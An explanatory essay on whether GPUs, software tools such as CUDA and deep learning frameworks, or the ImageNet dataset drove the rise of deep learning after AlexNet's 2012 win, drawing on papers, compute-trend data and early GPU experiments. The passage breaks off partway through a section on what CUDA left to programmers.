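# Did GPUs or software drive the spread of deep learning after 2012?

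## What happened in 2012 and what had to be in place

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, and most current AI systems use it. Before 2012, few computer-vision researchers took it seriously. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual image-recognition contest and won by a wide margin. The network became famous as AlexNet, after Krizhevsky. Within a year or two, most of computer vision had switched to neural networks, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu then deployed them widely. People still disagree about why deep learning spread so quickly and why it did so at that time.

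The usual explanation is the combination of plentiful labelled training data and graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built to draw images that do many simple calculations at once. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022), a retrospective on the field, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, both give this explanation, and neither includes software in it. But researchers had run neural networks on GPUs since 2004, eight years before AlexNet, so it is hard to believe that the chips were all that had been missing. A second camp therefore credits the software that made these awkward chips usable by ordinary programmers. A third credits ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the contest, together with the public proof that the contest provided.

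Part of the disagreement is about what counts as hardware and what counts as software. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes neural networks, ImageNet and CUDA as separate strands that met in AlexNet. CUDA is Nvidia's software for writing general programs for its GPUs, but many accounts group it with "GPUs", which can lead readers to credit the hardware with work a compiler did. The rest of the disagreement is harder to resolve because AlexNet used all of these things at once, and their contributions cannot be separated from a single win.

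### How training works

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights start out as small random numbers. Training adjusts them, one small step at a time:

1. In the forward pass, the program feeds in a batch of examples (128 images, for AlexNet) and computes each layer's output from the layer before, ending with a probability for every possible label.
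2. It compares those probabilities with the correct labels and condenses the mismatch into one number, the error E.
3. It works out, for every weight w, the derivative ∂E/∂w: how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The method for this, backpropagation, starts at the last layer and moves backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to get each layer's derivatives from those of the layer after it.
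4. It changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version the new weight is w − η·∂E/∂w, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

AlexNet went through its 1.2 million training images about 90 times. It updated its roughly 60 million weights after each batch of 128 images, or about 840,000 times in total.

Nearly all of this computation is matrix multiplication. For a layer with N inputs and M neurons, the weights form a matrix W with M rows and N columns, and a batch of L examples forms a matrix X with N rows and L columns. The layer's output is then f(WX + B), where B holds a constant for each neuron and f is the simple function. The product WX takes M × N × L multiplications, while f needs only M × L evaluations. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, put a network into this form to run it on a graphics card.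 The backward pass needs two more products of the same size. If G holds the derivatives of the error with respect to WX + B, then G times the transpose of X gives the derivatives for the weights, and the transpose of W times G gives the signal for the layer below. One training step therefore takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass.

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Its first layer has 96 filters, each with 363 weights (11 by 11 pixels in three colours), and produces 290,400 outputs. Each output takes 363 multiplications, so the layer needs about 105 million per image. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) presents such a convolution as seven nested loops, then explains how to turn it into an ordinary matrix product, with each filter as a row of one matrix and each patch of the image as a column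 of the other.

A GPU suits this work for two reasons. First, each entry of the product can be computed independently, so a chip with hundreds of small processors can compute hundreds of entries at once. Second, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers. The arithmetic per number fetched therefore grows with n, and on large matrices the processors can keep calculating without waiting for data. The advantage shrinks on small matrices, as Chetlur and colleagues point out.

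### From the chip to the user

Someone who wants to sort photographs of birds has no interest in any of this. By the late 2010s such a person could ignore nearly all of it, because several layers of other people's work lay between the user and the arithmetic. From the bottom up:

1. The GPU does the calculations.
2. CUDA lets a programmer write general programs for the GPU in a language close to C.
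3. Kernels are routines that each run one operation, such as a convolution, on the GPU, and maths libraries such as cuDNN supply kernels that specialists have already tuned.
4. A framework, such as Caffe, TensorFlow or PyTorch, lets the user describe a network in a few lines and then runs the training steps, derivatives included.
5. A pretrained model is a network that its makers publish with its learned weights, so that others can use or adapt it without training it from scratch.

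The layers above the chip are software abstractions, code that lets people use a machine without knowing how it works underneath. Each layer removes a particular kind of work. Without CUDA, programmers had to master graphics shading languages, which require knowledge of computer graphics, according to *Neural Network Implementation using CUDA and OpenMP* (2008). Without a kernel library, a team had to write and tune its own convolutions, then do it again for the next generation of chips. At a higher layer, Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, credit automatic differentiation, in which software works out the derivatives, with making it much easier to experiment with different approaches.

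The Toronto team had only the lowest of these layers ready-made. Krizhevsky wrote the convolution kernels himself and published them as *cuda-convnet*, a C++ and CUDA package that could also train networks with other architectures.

### The network and its result

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight layers, 650,000 neurons and about 60 million parameters, the weights and constants that training adjusts. The researchers trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, each with one of 1,000 labels. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

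The contest scored entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the system's five best guesses. The Toronto entry got 15.3%, and the runner-up got 26.2%. Support vector machines, an older and mathematically tidier method, had won the two previous contests, and Understanding AI reports that the 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 winner.

The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks. One network alone scored 18.2%, which would still have won by eight points. *Learning to Play* gives the size of the training set as 14 million images, but that is roughly the whole of ImageNet, and the contest's training set had only 1.2 million. Two of the seven networks did train on the full collection first. The other five trained only on the contest's images and together reached 16.4%, so 1.2 million images were enough to win.

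The result depended on techniques as well as on hardware, data and programming tools. The team used a neuron function, max(0, x), that let a small test network reach a given training error six times faster than the traditional function did. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. They also switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers at each training step, a technique called dropout, to keep the network from memorising its training images. The basic design was old, though. Understanding AI finds few differences in architecture between AlexNet and the networks that Yann LeCun built in the 1990s to read handwriting. AlexNet was much larger, with a thousand times as many parameters as LeCun's 1998 network, which had 60,000.

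### The order of events

| Year | What appeared | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | First neural networks on consumer GPUs | Faster running of a network through graphics commands |
| 2007 | CUDA | General programming of Nvidia GPUs |
| 2009 | ImageNet | Millions of labelled photographs |
| 2012 | AlexNet | A decisive win in a public contest |
| 2013 | Caffe | A framework with pretrained models |
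| 2014 | cuDNN | Nvidia's library of tuned kernels |
| 2015 | TensorFlow | Google's framework |
| 2017 | PyTorch | Facebook's framework |

Several of these dates depend on what one counts. *Implementing Neural Networks on GPU Hardware* (Gauntt, 2010) lists a 1998 program that ran a Kohonen map, which groups similar inputs together, on a graphics workstation. Oh and Jung's 2004 system only ran a network that was already trained. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained one on a GPU in 2005, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*. Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006 but did not release the first public beta until February 2007 (NVIDIA, 2007). Version 1.0 followed in June, according to Nvidia's release notes.

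Caffe was probably released in December 2013, because in June 2014 *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) referred to the first six months since the framework's public release. Modular (2025), a software company, dates TensorFlow to 2015, and Facebook puts the launch of PyTorch in early 2017. Torch7 dates from 2011, so at least one framework existed before AlexNet.

### Breakthrough and spread

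People often combine two questions when they ask what caused the deep learning boom. The first is what allowed a few specialists to make the breakthrough, meaning the first convincing result. The second is what allowed the method to spread to many other people afterwards. The answers may differ because the two groups had different skills. Krizhevsky could write fast GPU code, but most of the people who later used neural networks could not, and had no reason to learn.

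Caffe, cuDNN, TensorFlow and PyTorch all came after AlexNet, so they can't have contributed to the 2012 breakthrough, though they may have helped deep learning spread afterwards. CUDA and ImageNet came before AlexNet and may have contributed to both.

The distinction between the breakthrough and its spread also affects how much weight testimony deserves. In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". Their account of the breakthrough deserves weight because they took part in it and are crediting someone else's work. It is much weaker evidence about the spread, because they had already solved the programming problem that might have stopped others. Jia and colleagues address the spread when they write that replicating a published network could take a researcher or engineer months, and when they list users of Caffe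 in speech recognition, robotics, neuroscience and astronomy. They were also presenting Caffe as a way to save those months. I expect they are right about the difficulty, but their word alone cannot establish that it was the main obstacle.

### Why the answer can change from year to year

Economists call an input the binding constraint when its shortage limits the outcome at a given time, so that more of the other inputs helps little. Suppose people have labelled D images, and a laboratory's chips can process C images in the week it is willing to wait. The laboratory can then train on at most min(C, D) images, the smaller of the two numbers.

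Say that in the first year C is 100,000 and D is 1 million. The laboratory trains on 100,000 images. Doubling the labels changes nothing, while doubling the speed of the chips doubles the usable training set. Five years later the chips are fifty times faster, so C is 5 million, and D is still 1 million. The laboratory now trains on 1 million images, and more labels would help at once, while faster chips would add nothing. Training requires both chips and labels in both years, but chip speed is the limit in the first year and the number of labels is the limit in the sixth.

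In practice, one input can often substitute for another. The Toronto team cut random patches out of each photograph and mirrored them, which multiplied the number of distinct training images by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. This used cheap computing to get more out of expensive labels. The team wrote that without the extra images, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks.

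Hardware was the main constraint on the AlexNet team in 2012. The team found that ImageNet's 1.2 million training images were enough to train networks too big to fit on one GPU. The size of their network was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to wait for training. They therefore split the network across two GPUs, which cut top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a one-GPU network that had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. A few years earlier, when typical labelled collections held tens of thousands of images, a second GPU might have helped very little. A researcher who read the paper in 2013 and had the same GPUs and access to the same images, but had never written CUDA code, was limited by software instead.

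## The case for GPUs

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, was among the first to credit the hardware. It named memory and training time as the limits on the network's size and predicted that results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". The network had already improved as its builders made it larger and trained it longer, and removing any one of its middle layers reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. Using a second GPU improved accuracy by 1.2 points, which probably understates the benefit because the one-GPU network used for comparison was more than half the size of the full one.

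Researchers in the 1980s struggled to train networks with many layers, and many concluded that learning a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult. In the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton argued that this conclusion was wrong and that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". Sutskever told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the general-purpose GPU was "a key enabler" of neural networks' success. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) covers GPUs under the heading "Missing Ingredient: Hardware".

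Most of these accounts also mention data, though. The AlexNet team was waiting for bigger datasets as well as faster GPUs. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) makes the stronger claim that a lack of computing power would have held neural networks back even if the data had existed earlier. That is very likely true, but it doesn't show which mattered more, since a lack of data might equally have held the networks back on faster machines.

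### What faster chips change

According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, GPUs do more work for the same power because they use many slower cores, and running a core faster takes disproportionately more power. Sixteen GPU cores running at a quarter of the speed of one core in an ordinary processor (a CPU) can do four times as much work for the same power. GPUs can also move data between memory and processor faster than CPUs can. Kurt Keutzer of the University of California, Berkeley, told *Communications of the ACM* that people often overlook this advantage.

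Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) report in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that moving neural networks to GPUs made them 5 to 15 times faster in 2009 and more than 35 times faster by 2012. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) gives a similar range, roughly 10 to 100 times.

A 35-fold speed-up lets a researcher train many more networks. At one thirty-fifth of the speed, AlexNet would have taken about 190 days to train instead of five to six. In a year, a student could train about 66 such networks one after another with the GPUs, but only about two without them.

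The AlexNet team needed many training runs. They measured the effect of individual design choices. One way of normalising the neurons' outputs cut top-5 error by 1.2 points, overlapping the regions that the network summarises cut it by 0.3, and randomly changing the colours of the training images cut top-1 error (the share of images for which the first guess is wrong) by more than a point. Each measurement means training another network without the feature. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. The team also adjusted the learning rate by hand, dividing it by ten whenever progress stalled, which is practical only if the stalls come days apart rather than months. Five of the seven networks in the winning entry were copies of the basic design. Training those five in sequence on one pair of GPUs takes about four weeks, and at one thirty-fifth of the speed it takes more than two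 and a half years.

Cheap computation also lets people test ideas that others have written off. Someone in 1990 who trained a small network with many layers and got a poor result could not tell whether the method was bad or the network was too small. Finding out would have required training a much larger network, which nobody could afford. Researchers can test some ideas on small networks, as Krizhevsky and colleagues did when they compared neuron functions on a four-layer network, but they can see the benefit of size only by training large ones.

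### A thousand machines or three

Two projects from 2012 and 2013 come close to a controlled comparison. In the first, described in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled images from the internet. They wanted to find out whether a network could learn to detect faces without being told which images contained them, and found that it could. They trained the network on Google's CPU cluster.

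The following year, a group at Stanford with one co-author from Nvidia repeated the experiment on GPUs. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, used ordinary servers, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards. The best neuron in their 1.8-billion-parameter network distinguished faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing. They then trained a network more than six times as large.

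| | Google, 2012 | Stanford, 2013 | Stanford, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 billion connections | 1 billion parameters or more | 11 billion parameters |
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Training time | 3 days | A couple of days | About 3 days |
| Reported cost of equipment | About $1 million | About $20,000 | No figure |

The costs come from The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), which took them from another publication. The article does not specify which Stanford system cost $20,000. It was probably the three-machine one, because $20,000 split across 16 servers would be only $1,250 each, including four graphics cards and fast networking. According to Parrish's *Nvidia GPUs Can Outperform Google Brain*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed a larger saving, putting both the cost and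 the energy use at a hundredth of Google's. On either figure, a university group could run an experiment in 2013 that only a very large company could run a year earlier. Coates and colleagues wrote that Google's level of resources was probably beyond most deep learning researchers.

Each of the two gaming cards Krizhevsky used to train AlexNet averaged roughly 200 times as many operations a second as each of Google's machines. This comparison uses estimates of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI puts Google's network at 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (operations on decimal numbers) and AlexNet at 4.7 × 10¹⁷, so the two needed similar amounts of arithmetic. Dividing these totals by the training time and the number of machines or cards gives about 2.3 billion operations a second for each of Google's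 machines and about 500 billion for each of Krizhevsky's cards.

But 2.3 billion operations a second is very slow for a machine with 16 cores, since a single core of that period could do several billion. Google's cluster probably spent most of its time moving data or waiting for it. If so, much of the gap came from the difficulty of spreading one network over a thousand machines, and the comparison exaggerates how much better the GPU was as a chip. It doesn't exaggerate the practical benefit, because researchers with GPUs didn't need a thousand machines.

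The Stanford result also depended on difficult programming. The group's first routine for the network's main computation ran at 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They rearranged the network so that blocks of neurons took input from the same patch of the image, which let them adapt an existing, highly tuned routine for multiplying matrices. The new version reached 885 billion operations a second on the same card. The group also needed fast links between servers. Over ordinary Ethernet, copying 250 million parameters to another machine would have taken at least eight seconds, while the GPU needed only milliseconds per image to compute the updates.

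Extra computation did not always help. The 11-billion-parameter network was worse than the 1.8-billion-parameter one at recognizing faces (86.5% against 88.2%), and worse still at recognizing cats. Coates and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found algorithms and an architecture that made good use of the larger size. AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters and was trained with a label for every image, had far more influence than either of these larger networks.

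### Training compute before and after 2010

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. Training compute doubled about every 21.3 months until 2010 (95% interval: 17 to 29). From 2010, excluding a group of exceptionally large corporate projects, it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0). Over ten years, the earlier rate multiplies compute by about 50 and the later rate by about two million.

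The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Thompson and colleagues infer that for decades researchers spent about the same amount of money running these models and got whatever computing power the latest machines could provide. This pattern fits a field held back by its hardware, but it also fits one in which most people used the computer on their desk and had no great wish for a bigger one.

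After 2010, compute grew much faster than chips improved. The move to GPUs gave a gain of about 35 times by 2012, or only about five doublings. Most of the rest came from running more chips for longer. Thompson and colleagues note that AlexNet used two GPUs, while a 2017 image-recognition network took eight GPUs more than ten days and a 2019 one took about 1,000 of Google's own AI chips six days. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

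Cause and effect are hard to separate here because companies buy thousands of chips for a method after they have seen it work. The steep rise in training compute after 2012 is therefore partly a result of deep learning's success, and the same curve would appear if better software or the ImageNet contest had created the demand. The starting date is not independent evidence either, since Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 partly because training large models on GPUs was already common by then. Choosing 2012 instead hardly changes their estimates, and they see no sudden jump at either date. Their sample includes only 19 systems from before 2010, and its selection rules favour famous systems, which tend to be large.

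Thompson and colleagues looked for a more direct link between the computation a network uses and its performance on ImageNet. Differences in computation accounted for 43% of the variation in performance, and they estimated that halving the error rate takes roughly 500 times as much computation. According to the AlexNet team's epilogue, the best networks had cut the error to a third by 2015. Epoch AI estimates that ResNet-152, one of the leading networks that year, used about 21 times AlexNet's compute, which would lower the error by a factor of only 1.4 on Thompson and colleagues' curve. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better designs. A defender of the hardware account can reply that people found those designs by running many experiments on GPUs. This is plausible, but Sevilla and colleagues' data cannot confirm it because they count only the compute used in the final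 training run.

Training compute for frontier language models has continued to grow, rising fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so spending still contributes much more to the growth in compute than better chips do. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet.

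### Why neural networks gained most

Faster chips were available to every method, so the hardware account also has to explain why neural networks benefited more than their rivals. One answer is what the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it suits the available tools, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning is a leading example. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by 1989, but the CPUs of the time handled large matrix multiplications badly. Engineers designed special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but demand was too low to cover the cost of development. Video game sales later funded the GPU, which happened to be good at matrix multiplication.

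Hooker's definition includes software, so supporters of either explanation can cite it. For decades most AI researchers wrote logical rules by hand, and the popular languages LISP and Prolog suited that work very well. People who wanted to build neural networks had no equally suitable language, and most used low-level languages such as C++. By Hooker's account, neural networks happened to lack both suitable programming tools and suitable chips, and gaining either could have helped them.

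GPUs also suited methods other than neural networks. Sevilla and colleagues note that by 2008 researchers had run support vector machines, the method behind the ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011, on GPUs. Neural networks and support vector machines differ in what they can do with extra computation, and Thompson and colleagues illustrate the general point with a simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 variables were relevant. A model given just those 10 needed 15 observations to make good predictions. A flexible model given all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations to do equally well, or 175 with a technique that discourages the use of unnecessary variables. That technique saved much less computation than data. With enough data, however, the flexible model outperformed a model whose designer had picked nine of the ten variables correctly and one wrongly.

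Neural networks resemble the flexible model, and the hand-designed vision systems of the 2000s resemble the expert's nearly correct one. More data and computation improve the expert's model only up to a point, because it leaves something out. The computation needed to train a neural network grows with the number of parameters times the number of examples, so if the parameters have to increase in proportion to the examples, ten times as much data takes a hundred times as much computation. On this view, cheap computation favoured neural networks less by luck than because they were the method best able to use it.

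### Are data and ideas a result of computing?

In *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026), Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson of MIT FutureTech argue for the boldest version of the hardware account, in which the other ingredients of deep learning are products of computing power. They point out that many of the basic ideas are old. Claude Shannon described the statistical prediction of text in 1948, Frank Rosenblatt invented a simple artificial neuron in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962, and several people discovered early forms of backpropagation before it came into general use in the 1980s. With faster machines, researchers would have gotten impressive results sooner, seen which of these ideas deserved attention, and attracted people and money. The huge collections of text that today's models learn from exist only because cheap computers put billions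 of people online.

Brown and Fogelson support this with an estimate of what 10²⁶ FLOP, about the amount they assume for a current frontier model, would have cost at different times, in today's dollars:

- In 1946, on the early computer ENIAC, about $9 billion trillion, or 70 million times the current output of the world economy.
- In 2012, on the supercomputer Titan, about $12 billion.
- In 2026, on rented Nvidia chips, about $105 million.

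The price of computing fell by a factor of around 700 billion between the first two dates and by a factor of only 114 after that. (The post gives the first factor as 719 trillion, which does not fit its own dollar figures.) Better programming could not have made up for a shortage on the scale of 1946, so the argument is convincing over seven decades. It is much weaker as an explanation of why deep learning spread in 2012 and not in 2007, because the price changed far less between those years and smaller obstacles could have made the difference.

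The claim about data is also weaker for ImageNet than for text. Its photographs came from the web, which depends on cheap computers, but the organisers paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Computing power made the project possible, but someone still had to decide that labelling millions of photographs was worth the effort.

### Why not several years earlier?

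The strongest objection to the hardware account is that GPUs capable of training neural networks were on sale long before 2012. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a neural network on a GPU in 2005. Sevilla and colleagues list a convolutional network trained on a GPU in 2006 and a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet had, in 2009. If a lack of suitable GPUs had been holding deep learning back, the boom should have started then.

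Defenders of the account reply that GPUs improved between 2005 and 2012. Each generation of cards was faster and had more memory than the last, and they became good enough for a network of AlexNet's size only around 2010. The speed-ups that Thompson and colleagues report, 5 to 15 times in 2009 and more than 35 in 2012, are consistent with this reply. At the 2009 ratios, AlexNet's five or six days of training would have taken about two to six weeks, which is bearable for a single run but discouraging for someone who needs dozens. Whether a card was good enough depended on people's patience as much as on the chip, so GPUs would have become practical gradually and at different times for different projects.

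Other fields turned to deep learning at about the same time. According to Sevilla and colleagues, speech-recognition researchers held a workshop on deep learning in 2009, and by early 2012 the dominant view in their field was that it would bring major advances. This was before AlexNet's win, so those researchers did not need ImageNet to persuade them. When separate fields with separate datasets turn to the same method within about three years, a common cause seems likely, and faster GPUs are an obvious candidate.

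CUDA is another possible explanation, since it had been available to all of these fields since 2007. The speed-up figures do not separate the effects of hardware and software, because they measure a program running on a card, and improving either one raises the figure. Coates and colleagues nearly tripled the speed of their main operation without changing the hardware. Part of the rise from 5–15 times to 35 may therefore have come from programmers learning to use GPUs well.

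## Neural networks already ran on GPUs from 2004 to 2011

If suitable chips had been enough, deep learning should have spread soon after 2005, when people first trained neural networks on GPUs. This argument ignores how much faster the GPUs were. A card that trains a network 1.5 times as fast as an ordinary processor gives people little reason to change how they work, while one that trains it 20 times as fast might. The length of the delay therefore depends on when GPUs became much faster than ordinary processors. Published speed-ups are a poor guide to this because they depend on the program each team chose for comparison. Some teams used a simple program on one processor core, which made the speed-up look larger, while others used routines that specialists had tuned for years.

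### Computing with pixels

Before CUDA, a programmer had to express every GPU calculation as a drawing task. Graphics cards run small programs called shaders to compute the colour of each pixel. A colour is a set of four numbers, and a shader can read stored pictures, called textures. The programmer could store numbers as a texture, write a shader that did arithmetic on them, tell the card to draw a rectangle, and read the answers from the colours of the pixels.

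Oh and Jung multiplied matrices this way in 2004 on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro. They stored the weights W and the inputs X as two textures and drew one rectangle covering the screen. For the pixel in row i and column j, the shader multiplied row i of W by column j of X, entry by entry, and added up the products. The sum was one entry of WX, stored as the pixel's colour. Another pass over the screen added the constants and applied the neuron function.

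Their network had only 30 neurons in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output). It used a window of 11 by 11 pixels to judge whether a point in an image was part of some text. The card took 0.53 seconds and an unnamed CPU took 11.74, assuming the times are in seconds, which is the basis for their 20-fold gain. Nearly nine-tenths of the card's time went on turning the data into textures. Gauntt lists another program from the same year, by Rolfes, that relied on hand-tuned assembly code.

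Oh and Jung had only run a finished network, and training one was harder to express as drawing. A shader sets only the colour of its own pixel and cannot read what the neighbouring pixels are computing. This lets the card process many pixels at once, in any order, but it makes adding up a long list of numbers awkward, and every neuron has to add up a list. Steinkraus and colleagues did it in several passes, each shortening the list. If each pixel adds up ten neighbouring numbers, for example, a sum of 1,000 numbers takes three passes. The team needed about twenty different shaders to train a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits.

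Their best usable result was a speed-up of 3.3 times over their own program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, using an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra and 1,000 hidden neurons. Intel's Math Kernel Library, a set of tuned routines for the same processor, made training 2.2 times as fast without a GPU, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as good CPU code. With 600 hidden neurons the card was barely faster than Intel's library (2.3 against 2.2), and with 200 it was slower.

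An ATI Radeon X800 reached 7.0 times the speed of the basic program, but the networks it trained made about twice as many errors. The card stored each number in 24 bits, 16 of them for the digits, for a precision of roughly one part in 65,000. Training adds many tiny changes to each weight, and changes smaller than that precision are lost in rounding. The card was still accurate enough to run a finished network. Nvidia's card, which used 32 bits, matched the CPU's accuracy in training too.

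Steinkraus and colleagues also could not tune their code properly, because neither Nvidia nor ATI had published enough about their chips' caches, the small, fast memories that hold data a processor will soon need again. Intel's library made full use of the Pentium's cache, but the team had to guess how the GPUs' caches worked, and their code ran well below the advertised speeds. Some of the GPUs' capacity probably went unused because the makers had documented too little.

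They still thought GPUs were promising. In their experience, some earlier attempts to run machine learning on special chips had failed because the hardware was expensive, came without libraries and was obsolete within a few years. A gaming card cost at most $500, and the latest generation had doubled their program's speed. They ruled out support vector machines, decision trees and several other methods for the GPU because those methods read memory too often.

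Ian Buck later helped remove the programming obstacle. His group at Stanford had developed Brook, which let people who knew C write programs for GPUs and which Nvidia describes as the precursor of CUDA. Buck took the work to Nvidia in 2004, according to The Next Platform, a news site about high-end computing. His group had struggled to find researchers who knew both computer graphics and a science such as molecular dynamics. Shader programming required that combination, which very few people who wanted to train neural networks had.

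### Convolution as matrix multiplication

Convolutional networks were slow and hard to program on any processor. Small filters produce very short loops, which waste time, and sliding a filter across an image requires reading from scattered places in memory. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, solved both problems by rearranging a copy of the image so that a whole layer could be computed as one matrix multiplication.

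Suppose an image has 3 by 3 pixels, with the values 1, 2, 3 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 7, 8, 9 at the bottom. A 2-by-2 filter fits on it in four positions. Filter A has the weights 1, 0 above 0, 1, so in each position it adds the top-left pixel to the bottom-right one. Filter B has 1, 1 above 0, 0, so it adds the two upper pixels. The program writes out the four pixels under each position as a row and multiplies each row by each filter:

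| Position | Pixels as a row | Filter A (1, 0, 0, 1) | Filter B (1, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Top right | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Bottom left | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Bottom right | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 14 | 11 |

The pixel rows form a 4-by-4 matrix, and the filters, written as columns, form a 4-by-2 matrix. Their product contains all eight results. This takes extra memory, because nine pixels become 16 numbers and the centre pixel appears in every row. With 5-by-5 filters, a pixel well inside a large image appears 25 times. The backward pass becomes a matrix product in the same way.

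With this trick and a tuned CPU library, convolutional networks trained 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as before. A GPU version written in shaders raised that to 3.1 to 4.1 times. If the ends of those ranges correspond, the GPU version was only about a third faster than the improved CPU version. According to OpenGenus, a programming site that summarises the work, the shaders were held back partly because every pass had a fixed overhead on top of its arithmetic and the compiler could not optimise across passes.

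Running convolutions as matrix multiplications remained useful long after programmers stopped using shaders for neural networks. *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (Warden, 2015) reproduces a measurement from the thesis of Yangqing Jia, lead author of the Caffe paper. A network of AlexNet's design spent 95% of its GPU time, and 89% of its CPU time, in layers that the program ran as matrix multiplications. This technique belongs to the software side of the dispute, although it also let convolutional networks use the GPU's main strength.

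### What CUDA left to the programmer

After Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, programmers no longer had to express GPU computations as operations on pixels. Keechul Jung's group, which had used shaders in 2004, moved its text detector to CUDA a few years later, in *Neural Network Implementation using CUDA and OpenMP*. The detector ran about 15 times as fast as on a CPU. Supplying the GPU with data was still the slow part, so to reach that speed the group had to spread data preparation over several CPU cores, which made the program four times as fast as with the GPU alone.

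Tramel (2025), in *CUDA Perceptron in 2008*, recalls running neural networks on consumer Nvidia cards as a student in 2007 and 2008, unaware that others were working on the same problem. He got a good speed-up but dropped the project before tackling training. He had no funding and no mentor in the field, and one of his professors told him that neural network research was dead. He now thinks there were too few large datasets for the work to have had much impact. Tramel is recalling events from seventeen years earlier, but he already had a GPU and CUDA, so he did not stop for lack of either.

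The first large training speed-ups over well-tuned CPU code came in 2009. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used an Nvidia GTX 280 with 1 gigabyte of memory to train deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They compared it with a dual-core processor running one of the fastest matrix libraries available. On networks in which every input connects to every neuron, the card was 12 to 72 times as fast. Training the largest of these, with 45 million parameters, on a million examples took 29 minutes on the card and more than a day on the processor. Earlier deep belief networks typically had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters.

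The GPU sped up training only about 10 times for networks in which each neuron connects to one patch of the image. Training these networks involves many small matrices instead of a few large ones, so the GPU could not keep all its processors busy.

The highest speed-ups arose partly because the CPU took longer per weight on larger networks. The second-largest network in the comparison had 8.8 times as many weights as the second-smallest. The GPU took 7.5 times as long on it, and the CPU 31 times as long. If the CPU had kept the same speed per weight, the GPU's speed-up on the larger network would have been about 19 times instead of 68. Anyone using that computer and library still saved the time, but the higher figure overstates the difference between the chips.

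CUDA had simplified the language, but speed still depended on two things that the programmer had to manage by hand.

- **Transfers.** The card has its own memory, and copying data into it from the computer's main memory is slow. Raina and colleagues report that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which the calculation itself was only 0.5%. That share is impossibly small, because it implies 20 trillion operations a second from a card that could do about one trillion. At the card's top speed, the calculation would have taken about 2 milliseconds. Even so, copying could have taken up to nine-tenths of the time. Their solution was to keep all the weights on the card throughout training and to send over the examples in large batches.
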